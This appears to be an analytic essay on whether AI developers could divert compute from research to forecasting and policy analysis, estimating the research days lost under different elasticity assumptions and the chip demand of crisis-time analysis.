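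But the leading developers' share is probably rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration, Epoch AI starts them at 20% and lets their compute quadruple every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At that point, their growth would depend on how quickly the world could make new chips, and analysts would have little other capacity to use.

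## Whether the two uses compete for the same chips

Analysis would not compete with AI research for chips if the two needed different hardware. A forecast or policy report needs chips that run a finished model, whereas most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. If a shortage of experiments limits research, extra chips for running models would speed it up little, and analysts could use them with almost no effect on research.

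Most AI chips can serve both uses. An H100 running a forecasting agent could instead train an experimental model, so using it for forecasting means giving up an experiment it could have run.

### How quickly chips change jobs

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly GPUs can be reallocated. On August 7, the company restricted its Astra model to research environments with stronger security after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI reports that the increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the comparison, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

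The data cover only reinforcement learning, so they show researchers switching between models, not a developer moving chips from research to policy analysis. But reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, and forecasting agents also use chips to generate answers, so moving chips from one to the other is a small technical step.

Chips can't always be reassigned so easily. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service its training runs needed, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. The restrictions applied to more than one model, so probably few teams were ready to use the idle chips.

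Research also needs more and more inference. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small, but research agents increasingly need the same chips as analysts do.

The argument for separate hardware is stronger for chips designed only to run finished models, and for older GPUs at sites without the fast connections that large training runs need. Analysis on such hardware takes nothing from those runs, though it can displace research agents or synthetic data generation. The two uses also compete when a developer orders new hardware, because inference and training chips both need factory capacity, memory and electricity.

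### What a diverted share costs

Suppose the speed of research varies with compute raised to the power b. If a developer gives up a share s of its research compute, the remaining speed is:

remaining speed = (1 − s)^b

With s = 1% and b = 1, research runs at 99% of its former speed, so a year of research loses about 3.7 days.

The value of b is uncertain, but it can be roughly estimated from spending. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that a developer minimising its costs would buy each input until the last dollar spent on it added as much research as the last dollar spent on any other. With constant returns to scale, b then equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is between 0.59 and 0.75, and use 0.67. *Preparing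 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts staff at about 70% of spending in research and development generally, which would leave about 0.3 for everything else.

The table shows how much research a developer would lose in a year. The programmes in brackets are the ones priced earlier, and they are compared with OpenAI's estimated research compute for 2026.

| Share given up | b = 0.3 | b = 0.67 | b = 1 |
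|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015% (10,000 daily forecasts at $0.10) | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 0.2% (50,000 long analyses) | 5 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 1% | 1.1 days | 2.4 days | 3.7 days |
| 10% (20,000 analysts using agents heavily, at a fifth of list price) | 11 days | 25 days | 37 days |
| 24% (the same analysts at half of list price) | 29 days | 61 days | 88 days |

If the developer could buy more chips immediately, it would replace the ones it gave up. At $25 billion a year for research compute, replacing 1% would cost $250 million. If it can't buy more, it loses the research those chips would have done. With b = 1, that research is worth more than $250 million only if the developer values a day of research progress at more than $68 million. With b = 0.67, the threshold is about $102 million, because the same chips contribute less to progress.

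The cost-minimising rule also weakens the argument that analysis is harmless because it uses inference. Suppose experiments take 60% of a research budget and the agents' inference takes 6%. Taking 1% of the budget from experiments cuts them by a sixtieth, which slows research by about 0.6 × 1/60, or 1%. Taking the same amount from the agents cuts their inference by a sixth, which slows research by about 0.06 × 1/6, also 1%. Giving up inference would slow research less only if the developer had more inference than it needed, for instance because some of its chips couldn't run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on inference for research, so outsiders can't tell whether developers have such a surplus.

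### More agents or more experiments

As agents take over AI research, the amount of research lost by diverting compute to forecasting and policy analysis could change a lot. How much it changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a developer can replace one input, such as researchers, with another, such as compute. For example, σ is 2 if a developer responds to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute by using 2% more compute per researcher.

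When σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one increasingly limits what the other can achieve. When σ is 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, so a second driver is no use without a second taxi.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and compute into 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

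The baseline estimate is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionally, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. If the largest training run grows tenfold while computation halves in price, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, yet their share of spending rose, which suggests the companies could not do without them. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that research needs experiments and staff in fixed proportions.

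Neither estimate is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changes in their data, which seriously weakens their test of how much those experiments matter. The baseline estimate also falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculate compute prices differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

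What each estimate would mean for analysis can be worked out from the function Whitfill and Wu used, which combines compute K and research labour L:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

In the next table, K and L both start at 1, and compute accounts for two-thirds of the cost, so γ = 2/3. Agents then increase research labour tenfold while experiment compute stays the same.

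| After a tenfold increase in research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort compared with the start | 3.2 times | 2.2 times | no change |
| Further gain from doubling experiment compute | 30% | 59% | 100% |
| Research lost in a year by giving up 1% of experiment compute | 1.2 days | 2.4 days | 3.7 days |

If σ is close to zero, a tenfold increase in agents achieves nothing without more experiments. Chips that can only run finished models would be almost useless to research, so analysts could have them, but taking chips that can run experiments would harm research the most. If σ is 2.58, research agents can make good use of nearly any inference chip, so analysts would compete with them directly, while losing experiment chips would do research less harm.

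### Will research run short of experiments?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines how far AI research could accelerate without more chips. In the function above, any σ below 1 sets a maximum speed, however many AI researchers there are. If compute and labour start with equal weights, the maximum is:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

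At about 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing, the speed-up would be limited to five or six times. At 0.83, the limit would be 32 times.

Davidson doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. They are based on modest changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best researcher at their company instead of the median one.

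Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the number of experiments could grow even if the number of chips didn't. Davidson argues that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This answers a possible objection that only experiments of that size count. The continued improvement is a good reason to doubt that σ is zero, but it is weaker evidence about how much faster algorithms would have improved with more large experiments.

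His best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would hardly limit the early stages of an acceleration but could limit later ones. Even on this fairly optimistic view, chips become more valuable as agents multiply. At σ = 0.83 with equal starting weights, a project that gives up 1% of its experiment compute loses 1.8 days of research a year at first, but 2.9 days after a thousandfold increase in research labour.

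If research accelerates, each lost day also means more lost progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the chance at about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. At three times today's pace, losing 3.7 days would mean losing as much progress as research now makes in 11 days.

Later work has not settled the question. Ho and Whitfill calculated that allowing for limited compute, with b at about two-thirds, cuts their estimates of the returns to automated research to a third of their original values, too low for progress to keep accelerating by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves the division of compute among its uses to future research.

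An experiment could answer the question more directly. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 59% more progress from doubling compute alone, b would be about 0.67. But managers competing for chips would have a reason to exaggerate.

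### Access, speed and peaks in demand

An agency that needs very little compute may still be unable to get it when it matters, sometimes because it lacks permission. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations approved by the US government. On the day OpenAI announced the model, the government allowed Anthropic to offer Claude Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. An institute outside those groups couldn't have bought forecasts from either model, even if it had the money.

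OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A short wait for a new model matters little for ordinary forecasting. New models were improving simple Metaculus bots by about 0.9 points a month in 2025, so being a month behind would lower a bot's score by about that much. A wait could matter more in a negotiation if the other side had the newer model. A developer's own staff get access earlier still. While OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 internally, its active researchers were producing more than twice as many tokens a day as they ever had with GPT-5.5.

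Other restrictions apply to particular subjects. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes safeguards that stop a task sent through OpenAI's API if the system flags an action. An agency investigating a cyberattack could have its analysis stopped halfway through, even though it had paid for the tokens.

Getting answers faster in a crisis also takes more compute. GPT-5.6 has an "ultra" setting that runs four agents in parallel by default, using more tokens to reach stronger results sooner. OpenAI also sells faster processing for urgent work. This lets one agency get ahead of other customers, but it can't speed up everyone's work at once.

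A programme can need far more chips on its busiest day than it uses on average. By the earlier upper estimate, 50,000 long analyses a year would keep an average of 2,900 H100-equivalents busy, or 0.2% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If a war broke out and governments wanted a month's worth of analyses in one day, the work would require about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of that capacity. Finishing in six hours would require 20%, assuming the agents could work that fast.

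Sharing chips solves this problem only if the peaks come at different times. Suppose 20 agencies each use 100 chips on a normal day and 3,000 in a crisis, and each has a crisis on 1% of days. If the crises were unrelated, more than three agencies would be in crisis on the same day less than once in 50 years, so 10,700 chips would almost always be enough. If one event sends all 20 agencies into crisis together, they need 60,000 chips, which is 23 times their average use. Banks, newspapers and worried citizens would add to the demand by asking about the same event.

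Keeping 60,000 H100s in reserve would cost about $1.05 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. Borrowing them from research would be far cheaper. They would be about 7% of the chips OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, and lending them for a day would set research back by less than two hours, even with b = 1. Many training runs can save their progress and resume later. But most of OpenAI's switch in August took place over a week, and a government in a crisis may have only hours, so the developer would have to agree beforehand which jobs to stop and have secure systems ready for the government's work.

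### Who would give up the chips?

People who think a small share is easy to grant can point to that same week in August, when OpenAI described its total GPU allocation as "largely unchanged" after a fall of about 2%. That is ten times the share of research compute that 50,000 long analyses would need. OpenAI also accepts a much larger overhead for safety. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Cutting the least promising experiments might also slow research less than the formula suggests, because the last 200 or so of the 910 experiments in SkyPilot's project produced almost no improvement.

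Research managers can reasonably object that they rarely know in advance which experiments will fail and that, judging by the August figures, other teams quickly take up most of the chips one project can't use. OpenAI describes "a compute-constrained world" in which demand for models is growing faster than capacity. Monitoring gets its chips because the company now requires it before certain training runs can go ahead, but research can continue without a better forecast of next year's elections. There are also other worthy causes besides analysis, and if 20 causes each received 1%, research would lose a fifth of its compute, or 73 days a year with b = 1. In a close race, even a few days might decide which company releases a model first.

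This calculation changes when users pay for the chips. If tokens cost a developer half of their list price, customers who use 1% of its research compute pay $500 million for chips that cost $250 million. With b = 1, the developer gains by selling to them unless it values a day of research at more than $137 million. If tokens cost a fifth of list price, that threshold rises to $342 million. The developer can therefore gain by giving up quite valuable research to serve a ministry that buys analyses at list price, or any other customer. A forecasting team inside the company brings in no such revenue, so it has to convince managers that its advice is worth more than the experiments they would give up.
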